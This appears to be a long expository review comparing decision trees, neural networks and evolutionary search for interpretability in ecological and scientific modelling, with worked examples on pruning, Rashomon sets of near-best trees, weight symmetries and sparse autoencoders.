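# Interpretability and accuracy in scientific modelling: decision trees, neural networks and evolutionary search compared

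## What do the three methods produce, and what does it mean to understand it?

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a rule that turns measured inputs into a prediction. An ecologist might use a site's rainfall, temperature and vegetation to predict whether a species lives there, and a hydrologist might use last week's rain to predict tomorrow's river level. When theory does not supply the rule, researchers fit it to data. Decision trees, neural networks and evolutionary search are three established ways of doing this. They differ in how much of the resulting rule a person can read, a property usually called interpretability.

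*Machine learning methods without tears*, a primer for ecologists by Olden, Lawler and Poff (2008), covers classification and regression trees, artificial neural networks and evolutionary computation. Olden and colleagues had found only modest use of machine learning in ecology compared with other disciplines, and they suspected that the methods looked too unlike the statistics ecologists knew. For each method, the primer gives the background, some ecological applications, the steps of building a model, the strengths and weaknesses, the software and a worked example. The selection is sensible for a primer but awkward for comparing readability, because evolutionary computation is not the same sort of thing as a tree or a network.

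### Fitting a model and testing it

Fitting starts with records whose outcomes have already been measured. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review for ecologists (Pichler and Hartig, 2022), describes two components, a loss function that measures prediction error and an optimiser that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. For a numerical outcome, the loss is commonly the mean squared error, which is the average over all records of the squared difference between observation and prediction.

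A model with a low loss on its training records may still predict new cases poorly. Suppose surveyors counted a plant at 200 sites, with some error in every count. A tree with 200 end points, one per site, reproduces all the counts exactly, including the errors, but may be useless for predicting the count at another site. This fault is called overfitting. A model that predicts the average count everywhere has the opposite fault, underfitting. Researchers therefore keep part of the data out of training and score the model on these held-out data. When records are scarce, they often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

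Large neural networks are an exception to the classical account of overfitting, in which more flexible models are more likely to overfit. Pichler and Hartig note that these networks seem to need more parameters to predict new cases well than that account would allow, and that researchers still dispute why.

Held-out data show how well a model predicts data like those it was trained on. They usually come from the same survey as the training data, so they share its biases. If botanists worked mostly along roads, distance to the nearest road will predict where the plant was recorded in both sets of data, without showing what the plant needs. Pichler and Hartig point out that the best predictive model need not be the causal one, and an ecologist who wants to know where the plant will grow in a warmer climate needs something closer to the causal one. Greener and Kandathil (2022), writing for biologists,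 say that the aims of prediction and understanding often conflict. More generally, Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for an interpretation when the score on the test data doesn't capture everything they want from the model.

### Trees, networks and evolutionary search

A decision tree is a sequence of questions about the inputs, with one prediction at the end of each path. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives an example using simulated applications for bank credit. Customers who already have a loan with the bank are refused. The rest are refused if their balance is below 10,354.5. Those who remain get the credit if they are older than 26.5 and are refused otherwise. The end of each path is called a leaf, and this tree has four. Software usually grows a tree one question at a time, choosing the split that helps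 most at that moment.

A neural network is made of connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, s), which keeps a positive sum s and replaces a negative one with zero. Units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units, and there may be many layers of them. Training typically starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. Lek and Guegan (1999), in *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction*, recommended networks to ecologists as universal and highly flexible function approximators, meaning that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous relation as closely as one likes. Ordinary training does not push the weights towards values that mean something to an ecologist.

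Evolutionary search works on a population of candidate models. A program scores the candidates, keeps the better ones, recombines their parts, changes some of them at random, and repeats the cycle many times. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that such a search needs only the score of each candidate, whereas the usual training of a neural network also requires information about how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter. A researcher using evolutionary search can therefore reward almost anything, including brevity. The researcher can also pursue accuracy and brevity as two separate goals and get a range of models, from short and rough to long and accurate.

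The search returns the same kind of object as its candidates. If they are formulas, the result is a formula, and the task is called symbolic regression. In *Niche modeling perspective on geographic range predictions in the marine environment*, Wiley, McNyset and colleagues (2003) used the Genetic Algorithm for Ruleset Prediction, which evolves a set of rules, to predict where coastal and bottom-living fishes occur. The candidates can also be trees or neural networks. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes several methods that evolve neural networks, including NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen used in 2002 to evolve a network's weights together with its wiring.

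Decision trees and neural networks are kinds of model, while evolutionary search is a way of finding one. Quite different searches can produce the same kind of model. Marton's thesis, for example, covers trees that are grown greedily, trees that are evolved, trees that are provably the best of their size, and trees fitted by the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

The search method can determine whether a decision tree finds the true pattern in the data. *Evolving Features vs Evolving Entire Trees with GP for Interpretable Survival Analysis* (Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial patients, each described by two numbers, x0 and x1. A patient's survival time came from one of two distributions, depending on whether exactly one of two conditions held: x0² + x1² ≤ 0.6, and x0·x1 ≤ 0. Neither condition alone separates the two groups. A greedy algorithm,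 which takes the best immediate split, failed to recover the groups from x0 and x1, even when it was also given x0² + x1² and x0·x1 as inputs. Evolving the whole tree recovered the groups every time, as did an exact optimiser that received evolved conditions as inputs. The researchers had limited the evolutionary search to the mathematical operations this problem required, which made it easier than a search on real patient data would be. Still, a reader would have found the greedy tree as easy to follow as the evolved one, even though it got the groups wrong.

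### One function in three forms

Suppose the harm to an insect depends on the mismatch between the day it hatches and the day its food plant comes into leaf, and hatching too early is as bad as hatching too late. If x1 and x2 are the two dates on a scale from 0 to 1, the relation is |x1 − x2|, the size of the difference.

The gap between the two dates can be written as a one-line formula, |x1 − x2|. A network can compute it exactly by adding the outputs of two hidden units, max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). The unit that subtracts the earlier date from the later one gives the gap, and the other gives zero.

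The function is much harder to represent with a tree. Each of a tree's questions compares one input with a threshold, so the tree can only divide the square of possible inputs into rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and it must give a single prediction for each rectangle. A 10 by 10 grid requires 100 leaves. Within a cell away from the diagonal, x1 and x2 can each vary by 0.1, so the true value varies by 0.2. The best single prediction is the midpoint of that range, which errs by up to 0.1. Merging cells along the diagonal into five larger squares of four cells each reduces the count to 85 leaves without increasing the worst error. Halving the error on a regular grid takes 400 leaves, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 10,000.

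The tree has difficulty because the relation runs along the diagonal, while each split uses only one input. Schlender and colleagues describe the same problem with their artificial patients, whose groups have curved boundaries that splits on x0 and x1 can only approximate in many steps. They use an evolutionary search to build new inputs and give those to a small tree. This also works here, as a tree that receives x1 − x2 as an input needs nine leaves to reach the accuracy that the grid reached with a hundred.

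A tree suits other relations better. If a seed germinates only when the soil is both warmer than one threshold and wetter than another, a tree can represent this rule exactly with three leaves. The output of a network built from units like the two above cannot jump, so the network can only approximate each jump with a steep slope. A formula made of additions and multiplications cannot jump either, unless the researcher lets the search use a comparison such as "greater than".

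Readability therefore depends on how well the form suits the relation. Zhou and colleagues propose that every problem has a minimum complexity, that of the simplest model that captures it accurately enough, and that simple problems call for simple models that need no explanation. This is sound as far as it goes, but which model is simplest depends on which forms are allowed. The mismatch between insect and leaf is trivial to model if subtraction is allowed, but takes a hundred cases if the model can only compare one date with a threshold.

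The network's two units are easy to interpret because their weights were chosen by hand for that purpose. Training from random weights on noisy records can spread the same relation over dozens of units, none of which is as easy to interpret.

### Three senses of interpretability

The discussion so far has used "readable" in its everyday sense. Lipton complained that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three possible meanings.

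A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to a prediction. Lipton observes that for trees this can mean either following one prediction or grasping the whole tree, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. In the 100-leaf tree with well-placed cuts, anyone can follow the six to eight yes-or-no questions behind any single prediction, but hardly anyone can hold all 99 questions in mind.

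A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a plain meaning of its own. Lipton's example is a tree node that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The hand-built network is decomposable, since one unit is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2 and the other is the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. So is the big tree, whose leaves are statements such as "if x1 is between 0.3 and 0.4 and x2 is between 0.7 and 0.8, predict 0.4". A reader could agree with all hundred of these statements without noticing that together they amount to a subtraction. Plain meanings can also mislead. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

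Algorithmic transparency is about the fitting procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a single best solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Evolutionary search also does poorly by this standard, because it relies on chance and two runs can end with different models. Partly for this reason, the procedure Schlender and colleagues describe repeats the search on 30 different splits of the data.

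A short evolved formula is thus easy to work through, although the process that found it is not transparent in Lipton's sense. This conflicts with the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which presents the three senses as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The conflict is partly about terminology. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open path from input to output, and a formula easily meets that definition. It is still useful to distinguish a transparent formula from a transparent search process, because a scientist about to publish a formula has good reason to ask whether a second run would have produced the same one.

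In a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues class decision trees and symbolic regression as simulatable, and additive models, which sum one separately plotted curve per input, as decomposable. But they capped the trees at a depth of six questions, which allows at most 64 leaves, and also capped the size of the formulas. Without such caps, neither form is simulatable. Lipton had already argued that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The insect example supports this, since the network has two hidden units and the tree has a hundred leaves.

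People also differ in how much they can follow. Zhou and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the reader's background. A field biologist may not be able to follow a formula that a physicist understands at a glance.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

When a model is too large or complicated to read, researchers can still try to explain it after training. They may colour the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, report which past cases the model treats as similar, or train a small tree to imitate a large network. These are called post hoc explanations. A readable model is its own explanation, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, usually approximates it, and may be wrong about it. Researchers therefore need to measure the explanation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the opaque model does, separately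 from how well either of them matches the world.

Explaining a complex model after it is built lets researchers keep its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues defend this practice where no simple model captures the problem, and they ask only that an explanation convey something important about the model, even if it leaves much out. Billa and colleagues are warier, because an approximation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Lipton warns that if researchers tune explanations until users find them satisfying, the results may be plausible but false.

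### The conventional ranking

Decision trees are usually considered readable, neural networks opaque, and evolved models somewhere in between. *Proper decision trees* (2025) quotes Leo Breiman, a co-inventor of the standard method for growing trees: "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." In *Machine learning of poorly predictable ecological data*, Shan, Paull and McKay (2006) used field data to model the distribution of the southern brown bandicoot, an endangered Australian marsupial. They compared decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines (another opaque method) and genetic programming, the form of evolutionary search that breeds formulas or programs. The networks and support vector machines predicted marginally better, but no method predicted well, and Shan and colleagues judged the trees and evolved models more useful because people could understand them.

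This supports ranking networks low for interpretability, but not ranking evolved models in the middle, since Shan and colleagues grouped them with the trees. Not everyone ranks trees highest, either. The organisers of a 2012 symposium at the Ecological Society of America contrasted a predictive approach with an explanatory one and put classification and regression trees on the predictive side, next to random forests. They credited interpretability to statistical models of the kind that ecologists build from theory.

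The weakest part of the ranking is its middle place for evolutionary search, which is a way of finding models and can produce both readable and unreadable ones. If a researcher limits the search to four arithmetic operations and a dozen symbols, it will produce a formula that a hydrologist can check by hand. NEAT, which is also an evolutionary method, would produce a neural network from the same data.

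## How does a decision tree show its reasoning, and when does it stop being readable?

People consider decision trees readable because they can follow the path of questions behind each prediction. How much a scientist can conclude from that path depends on how the software chose the questions.

### Growing and pruning a tree

Take an invented survey of ten sites, with a plant present at five. The surveyors recorded each site's mean temperature and annual rainfall. To grow a classification tree, which predicts a category such as presence or absence, the software needs a score for how mixed a group of sites is. A common choice is the Gini impurity,

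G = Σ p_c (1 − p_c),

where p_c is the share of the group in category c. With two categories this equals 2p(1 − p). A group in which the plant grows everywhere, or nowhere, scores 0. The ten sites, half of them occupied, score 0.5, the highest value possible with two categories.

The software then tries every cut on every input. Suppose a cut at 12 °C puts four occupied sites and one empty site in the warm group, and one occupied and four empty sites in the cool group. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the cut lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, from 0.5 to 0.32. If no other cut lowers it further, this one becomes the first question in the tree.

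The search then repeats within each group. Among the five warm sites, only the empty one has less than 600 mm of rain, so a cut at 600 mm separates it from the rest. If the one occupied cool site is the driest in its group, another cut isolates it too. The tree then has four leaves and reproduces all ten records, but two of the leaves contain only one site each.

The review *Classification and regression trees* (2011) compares the two best-known programs. CART, the standard method that Breiman co-invented, uses the Gini impurity, and C4.5 uses entropy. Both measure how mixed a group is. When the outcome is a number, such as a plant's abundance, the software instead chooses the cut that most reduces the squared differences from the group means, and each leaf predicts its group's mean.

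A program that stops growing a tree as soon as the best available cut achieves little can miss a better tree. Suppose a plant grows only where it is warm and wet or cool and dry, and all four combinations of climate are equally common. A temperature cut leaves both groups half occupied, and so does a rainfall cut. The program would stop there, even though a tree that cuts on temperature and then on rainfall would sort every site correctly. *Lecture 36* (2012), a set of university notes for ecologists, therefore recommends growing a very large tree and pruning it back.

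Pruning puts a price on leaves. The software looks for the subtree with the lowest value of

share of records misclassified + C × number of leaves.

With C = 0.01 and a survey of 1,000 sites, an extra leaf has to correct more than ten mistakes to be kept. CART by default chooses C by ten-fold cross-validation. Ten sites are far too few for this, but if a larger survey supported the rainfall question and not the isolated cool site, the pruned tree would have three leaves.

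### Reading a path

Each leaf of the pruned tree is an if-then rule. If a site is at least 12 °C and gets at least 600 mm of rain, the tree predicts that the plant is present. If the site is that warm but drier, the tree predicts absence. If the site is cooler, the tree also predicts absence, although one of the five cool sites in the original survey had the plant. A botanist can dispute any of these rules without knowing how the software found them.

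However, a path can include tests that the prediction does not need. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example from a textbook dataset about whether the weather suits a game of tennis. One path runs "humidity high, outlook overcast, so play". In this tree, an overcast outlook leads to "play" whatever the humidity, and the humidity test is on the path only because it is needed to classify other days. A reader of the path would assume that humidity affected the answer.

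Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if at least one test can be removed and the remaining tests still guarantee the prediction. In trees that two programs built from a range of public datasets, an average of 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one program and 46.9% with the other. The lower figure came from a package that searches for optimal trees and was limited to six tests per path, so neither optimising a tree nor keeping it shallow removes the problem. In the worst case, a path tests every input although two would be enough. This happens with rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or E and F", because a tree has to rule out the earlier pairs before it reaches the last one.

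A path with unnecessary tests is still correct, and the tests are easy to remove. The researchers' program removed them from a whole tree in well under a second on average. The standard software doesn't remove them, so a path copied from its diagram may include unnecessary tests.

The order of the questions can also mislead. In the earlier example, a seed germinates only in soil that is both warm and wet. A tree can test warmth or moisture first, and the two versions agree on every seed. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, show that the order nevertheless affects a popular measure of importance, which credits each input with the fall in Gini impurity at its splits. If half the soils are warm and, independently, half are wet, a quarter of the seeds germinate and the impurity starts at 0.375. Testing warmth first lowers it to 0.25,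 and then testing moisture lowers it to 0, so moisture gets twice as much credit as warmth. Testing moisture first reverses this result.

The effect grows with more inputs. McTavish and colleagues simulated an outcome that required ten conditions at once and added two irrelevant inputs. Three trees with identical predictions gave very different importance scores, and some of the necessary inputs scored barely higher than the irrelevant ones. To fix this, they rewrite the tree as a minimal logical formula. For the warmth-first tree, the formula is "warm and wet", which puts neither condition first. The formula also works better when data are missing. If the temperature reading is missing and the soil is dry, the formula still gives a definite no, but a reader following the tree cannot get past the first question.

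### Smooth relations and model trees

A decision tree is awkward for representing even a single sloping line. If y rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x does, a tree needs 50 leaves to stay within 0.01 of it, and the thresholds in its diagram don't mark any particular change in the relationship. In *Newer Classification and Regression Tree Techniques*, Prasad, Iverson and Liaw (2006) list this among the drawbacks they found when modelling the ranges of North American tree species. Single regression trees approximated simple linear relations crudely, and their output for some species was coarse and discontinuous.

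Model trees deal with this by putting a linear equation at each leaf instead of a single number. The best-known version is M5, introduced in 1992 by J. Ross Quinlan, who also developed C4.5. M5 chooses the cuts that most reduce the spread of the outcome within the groups, fits a linear equation to the records at each node, and then prunes the tree. An invented model tree for a river might predict that tomorrow's flow will be 0.9 times today's if less than 20 mm of rain fell last week, and otherwise 0.7 times today's flow plus 0.3 times the rainfall. A hydrologist can recognise the first equation as a dry regime, in which the river drains slowly, and the second as a wet one, in which rain feeds it.

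For the insect, the equation x1 − x2 or x2 − x1 is exact wherever a rectangle lies wholly on one side of the diagonal, so only the squares that straddle the diagonal cause errors. Five such squares and eight exact rectangles keep the error within 0.1, so 13 leaves replace 85. To stay within 0.01, a model tree needs 148 leaves where a regular grid needed 10,000. That is still a lot of leaves for a subtraction, and the reader now has to interpret an equation at each one. M5 also blends each leaf's equation with those of the nodes above it to soften the jumps between leaves, so someone who applies the leaf's equation by hand may get a slightly different number than the program does.

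### Why a small change in the data can give a different tree

In the ten-site survey, the first split could just as well have been on rainfall. Suppose one of the cool, empty sites is wet and the occupied cool site is dry. A cut at 600 mm then puts four occupied sites and one empty site on one side, and one occupied site and four empty sites on the other, the same counts as the temperature split.

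Now suppose the surveyors had never visited the warm, dry, empty site. The temperature cut would leave an impurity of 0.18 and the rainfall cut 0.34, so the tree would cut on temperature first, and the warm group would need no further cuts. If they had missed the cool, wet, empty site instead, the two figures would swap and the tree would cut on rainfall first. One team would report that the plant needs warmth and the other that it needs rain, and each team's tree would classify eight of its nine sites correctly.

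Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, traced this instability to the many quite different models that fit the same data about equally well. He called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A slight change in the data can move the software from one of these models to another. Trees are especially prone to this because every later question depends on the first.

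Correlated inputs make near-ties between splits common. In a widely used dataset on breast tumours, the inputs include the area, radius and perimeter of the cell nuclei. A tree that splits on radius could have split on perimeter with almost the same result, but its diagram wouldn't show this. In ecology, elevation often stands in for temperature. A tree that splits on elevation may map a species well today but predict no change in a warmer climate, because elevation stays the same. A split shows that an input helped to sort these records, given the other inputs available, but not that it causes the outcome.

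The exhaustive search also favours inputs with many distinct values. An input with m distinct values offers m − 1 places to cut, and each is another chance to sort the sites well by luck. A temperature recorded to a tenth of a degree therefore has many more such chances than a soil type with only two values.

### Forests and boosted trees

Instability makes a tree harder to interpret, but it's also why averaging many trees improves prediction. In bagging, the software draws records at random from the data, with replacement, to make new samples the same size as the original dataset. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original records. The software grows a full tree on each sample and averages the predictions, so that errors specific to individual trees partly cancel.

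How far they cancel depends on how alike the trees are. If each tree's prediction has variance v and any two trees have correlation r, the average of B trees has variance

rv + (1 − r)v/B.

Averaging even 500 trees only halves the variance when the correlation between trees is 0.5, but reduces it to about a fifth when the correlation is 0.2. To lower the correlation, random forests restrict each split to a random subset of the inputs, which forces the trees to differ.

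Boosting adds small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The sum of their many small steps can follow a slope or a diagonal that a single tree of readable size cannot.

A forest does not have a single path that explains each prediction. A forest of 500 trees has 500 paths for every prediction, and the average of their results need not match any rule in any of the trees. One could in principle write the forest out as a single tree, since it still consists of thresholds. But if its trees cut each of two inputs in 50 different places, the cuts divide the possible sites into 51 × 51 = 2,601 rectangles. With three inputs, there are 132,651 boxes. Boosted trees with just one question each are an exception, because their sum is an additive model that a reader can still plot.

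Simplifying a collection of trees without changing any of its predictions helps only a little. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, took boosted collections of 100 trees, merged the trees that always agreed, and replaced each remaining tree with its smallest equivalent. On a set of credit records, this removed about a fifth of the leaves, which still left far more than anyone would read.

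Researchers can learn from a forest without reading each tree. Prasad and colleagues compared the bagged trees for each species and considered it reasonable to interpret a single tree when the trees varied little and shared their most influential splits. When the trees varied widely, a single tree was only one of several possible interpretations. This typically happened with species whose present range was strongly shaped by history that the inputs did not capture.

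In *Interpreting random forest analysis of ecological models*, Simon, Glaum and Valdovinos (2023) trained forests of 300 to 600 trees on simulations of a plant and its herbivore. They studied which inputs mattered and how they interacted, then reduced the behaviour to three ecological mechanisms. Simple linear models built on those mechanisms kept the forests' accuracy. However, because they had written the simulation themselves, they could calculate quantities that a field ecologist would seldom have, such as the number of seedlings maturing at equilibrium.

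### Optimal sparse trees

Another way to get more accuracy is to keep a single small tree but search for the best one instead of growing it greedily. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that greedy growth can produce trees arbitrarily larger than they need to be. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares a 16-leaf tree that CART grew on a classic test problem with a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT, an algorithm that finds the best possible balance between errors and leaves.

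GOSDT minimises the same sum that pruning uses, errors plus a penalty for each leaf, but over all possible trees instead of the subtrees of one greedy tree. With 20 yes-or-no inputs and at most four questions per path, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, according to *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm avoids checking most of them by calculating bounds. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.20, and the finished leaves of a half-built tree already add up to 0.21. Every completion of that tree would score at least 0.21, so the algorithm discards them all at once. It also stores the solution for each group of records it has solved, because different sequences of questions often lead to the same group.

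When the search finishes, it has proved that no better tree exists. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), which introduced GOSDT, adds that a user who stops early still learns how far from optimal the current tree could be. The method worked best with a small or moderate number of inputs. Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees also predict new cases better. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (2024) found that optimal trees were on average smaller and more accurate than greedy trees when the researchers tuned settings such as the permitted size.

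The proof of optimality applies only to the training records, the available inputs and the chosen penalty per leaf. In the roadside plant survey, the optimal tree would use distance to the road in whatever way scored best on the training records. The proof also does not show that the best tree is meaningfully better than the second best.

### The set of near-best trees

Researchers count the runners-up by computing the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the best tree scores 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, the set contains all trees that score 0.21 or less. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) were the first to list a complete Rashomon set for decision trees on real data, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether people released from prison were arrested again, they found about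 10¹² trees within 15% of the best.

That figure overstates the number of different findings, because many of the trees express the same rule with the questions in a different order. McTavish and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct rules remain, allowing at most three questions per path and a much narrower tolerance.

| Data | Near-best trees | Distinct rules |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 641 |
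| Wine quality | 6,936 | 436 |
| Breast tumours | 24,052 | 4,267 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 8,086 | 752 |

These are averages over five subsets of each dataset. The tolerance is slightly uncertain because the 2026 paper gives 0.01, while the group's 2025 paper gives 0.02 for the same starting counts on three of the datasets. The figure for breast tumours is too high because some of those rules differ only for impossible cell nuclei, with a large area and a small perimeter. Even so, each dataset has hundreds of genuinely different rules, all short enough to read and nearly as good as the best.

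Refitting the tree to resampled data, the obvious way to check for other near-best trees, finds very few of them. On one test problem, Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ near-best trees, while resampling methods produced some 20,000 distinct trees, most of which were outside that set. Getting much the same diagram from twenty refits therefore does not show that there are few alternatives.

When the data change slightly, the set of good trees changes less than the choice of best tree. Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the records from a survey about restaurant coupons, choosing people who shared a characteristic such as an income above a certain level. Most trees that had done well on the full data still did well, but a different tree could come first. This fits Breiman's account of instability, in which the good models barely change but the software picks a different one.

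A scientist can therefore ask what the near-best trees have in common. In a related survey about coupons for bars, two inputs recording how often people already went to bars were the most important in every near-best tree, so this is a reasonable finding about the survey whichever tree one chooses. On COMPAS, inputs that counted earlier offences were very important in some near-best trees, but their importance varied widely across the set, which a researcher with only one of those trees could not have known.

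Until recently, such checks were too slow for many datasets. Heile and colleagues now approximate the set with a program that uses good, quickly built trees to choose which branches of the search to explore. On a customer dataset with 472 yes-or-no inputs, the program took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours. It recovered at least 98% of the set on average on every dataset where they could check. It also processed 11 million records of simulated particle collisions in 40 minutes. The method of Arslan and colleagues lists the trees in order of quality and extends to regression trees, so ecologists can use it whether they predict abundance or presence.

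A scientist who has this list can choose a tree that fits existing knowledge in the field, for instance one in which more rain never lowers the predicted river level, and lose almost no accuracy. But it is just as easy to choose a tree because it supports a preferred conclusion. An ecologist who expected rainfall to matter could search the set for a tree that splits on rainfall first and publish only that one. It would look as accurate as the others, so readers could judge the claim about rainfall only if the ecologist also reported how many near-best trees don't use rainfall.

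## Why is a trained neural network hard to read, and what do its internal units reveal?

A trained neural network is hard to read because it consists of weights, and a single weight rarely means anything to a botanist, even in a network small enough to print on half a page. In a decision tree, each leaf is a statement that a botanist can dispute, even when the tree has too many leaves for anyone to read.

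### The equation and its size

With one hidden layer, the whole network fits on one line:

ŷ = c + Σ_j v_j · max(0, b_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i).

Here x_i is an input, w_ji is its weight in hidden unit j, and v_j is that unit's weight in the prediction ŷ. The constants b_j and c shift the units and the prediction up or down. With n inputs, each hidden unit has n incoming weights, one constant and one outgoing weight. Including the constant c, a network with h hidden units therefore has h(n + 2) + 1 parameters. An ecologist who predicts a plant's abundance from six site measurements, using four hidden units, must fit 33 parameters. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, Kingston, Maier and Lambert started with 15 inputs and five hidden units, which gives 86 parameters.

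Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters, according to the model card *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. Reading them at one per second, without stopping, would take more than 1,200 years.

### Why even a small network is hard to read

Take an invented network with two hidden units that predicts a plant's abundance from temperature T and rainfall R, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

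abundance = 3 + 2·max(0, T + R − 1) − 3·max(0, R − T).

Whether more rain raises or lowers the prediction for the plant depends on the temperature and the current rainfall. At a warm site with T = 0.8 and R = 0.5, only the first unit is above zero, and a little more rain raises the prediction by twice the increase in rain. At a cooler site with T = 0.3 and the same rain, only the second unit is above zero, and a little more rain lowers the prediction by three times the increase. At T = 0.6 and R = 0.8, both units are above zero, and a little more rain lowers the prediction by the same amount as the increase. At T = 0.3 and R = 0.1, neither unit is above zero, so a little more rain changes nothing.

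Both units take rain as an input, so no single weight gives its effect. Temperature helps determine which units are active, so the effect of rain also changes from site to site. Real plants may well respond to rain this way. A decision tree can also represent this dependence, but shows it as a branch. In the network, the reader has to work out from the weights where each unit switches on.

As long as the same units stay active, the network is an ordinary linear equation. The example network is four linear equations separated by slanted borders, much like a model tree with diagonal cuts. The number of equations grows quickly with the number of units. With 15 inputs, five such units can produce up to 32 equations, and 50 units can produce up to about 3.7 trillion.

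The hidden quantities also have no names in ecology. The second unit in the example is roughly "wetter than it is warm", a description an ecologist could accept, but a trained unit is more likely to compute something like 0.41 × rainfall − 0.73 × temperature + 0.18 × slope − 0.12.

### Different weights, same predictions

A reader who did manage to interpret a set of weights would face a further difficulty, because other weights could produce exactly the same predictions. The insect network shows this. It computes the gap between two dates as

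max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1).

If the two hidden units swap places, the sum is unchanged. But the first unit's weight on x1 goes from 1 to −1 and its weight on x2 from −1 to 1, while the second unit's weights change in the opposite direction. A researcher comparing the two networks' weights position by position would find the sign of every incoming weight reversed. With only five hidden units, there are 120 possible orders.

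Rescaling has the same effect. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change:

½ · max(0, 2x1 − 2x2) = max(0, x1 − x2).

Any positive number works in place of 2, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same function. The size of an incoming weight therefore means little without the outgoing weight.

Swapping and rescaling at least leave each unit's meaning intact, since one unit still measures how far x1 exceeds x2. The following network is more awkward:

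2·max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x1).

For dates between 0 and 1, this network also gives exactly |x1 − x2|. If x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.5, the result is 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but none of the network's three units measures how far x2 exceeds x1. Two researchers could each describe their own network correctly and still disagree about how "the network" calculates the gap.

Training on noisy data adds networks that merely perform alike. Kingston and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depended on earlier ones according to a known rule:

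x_t = 0.3x_(t−1) − 0.6x_(t−4) − 0.5x_(t−9) + noise.

One of their networks used only those three earlier values and had no hidden units, while another used all of the previous 15 values and had two hidden units. Their root mean squared errors on the noisy series were 0.544 and 0.542, and their outputs almost coincided on a plot. But in the larger network, the biggest connection weights (incoming times outgoing weight, summed over the hidden units) were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which the rule does not use. A hydrologist who chose by error alone would have picked the larger network. This is the same abundance of good models that Breiman described. The researchers could recognise the wrong model here because they had written the rule.

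### Describing a layer with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking at when a unit is active instead of at its weights. One of the insect network's two units is active exactly when x1 is the later date, regardless of how the units are ordered or scaled. Someone who saw only the dates that activated it could guess what it measures.

A hidden unit, or neuron, is hard to interpret if it is active for unrelated reasons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for this mixed activity was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons.

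Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three properties of an amino acid in a protein. Metal binding produces the activity (1, 0), a position in a helix produces (0, 1), and a disulfide bond produces (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is active for metal binding and for disulfide bonds, so neither property alone describes what it responds to.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-describes such a layer. Researchers first run the original network on many examples and record the layer's activity x each time. They then train an encoder, which turns x into a much longer list of feature activities,

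f = max(0, Wx + a),

and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activity from them,

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Each d_i is a fixed pattern of activity in the layer, and f_i is the amount of that pattern present in the current example. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activity plus a penalty proportional to Σ f_i. The penalty drives most features to zero on any one example, so a few active features must account for the layer's activity.

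In the two-unit layer, the activity (0.7, 0.7) could be 0.7 of the metal pattern plus 0.7 of the helix pattern, for a total of 1.4, or it could be 1.0 of the disulfide pattern. Training favours the second description because its total is smaller. The method assumes that the simplest mixture is the right one, which would be wrong for an amino acid that sat in a helix and also bound metal weakly. The autoencoder cannot distinguish the two cases.

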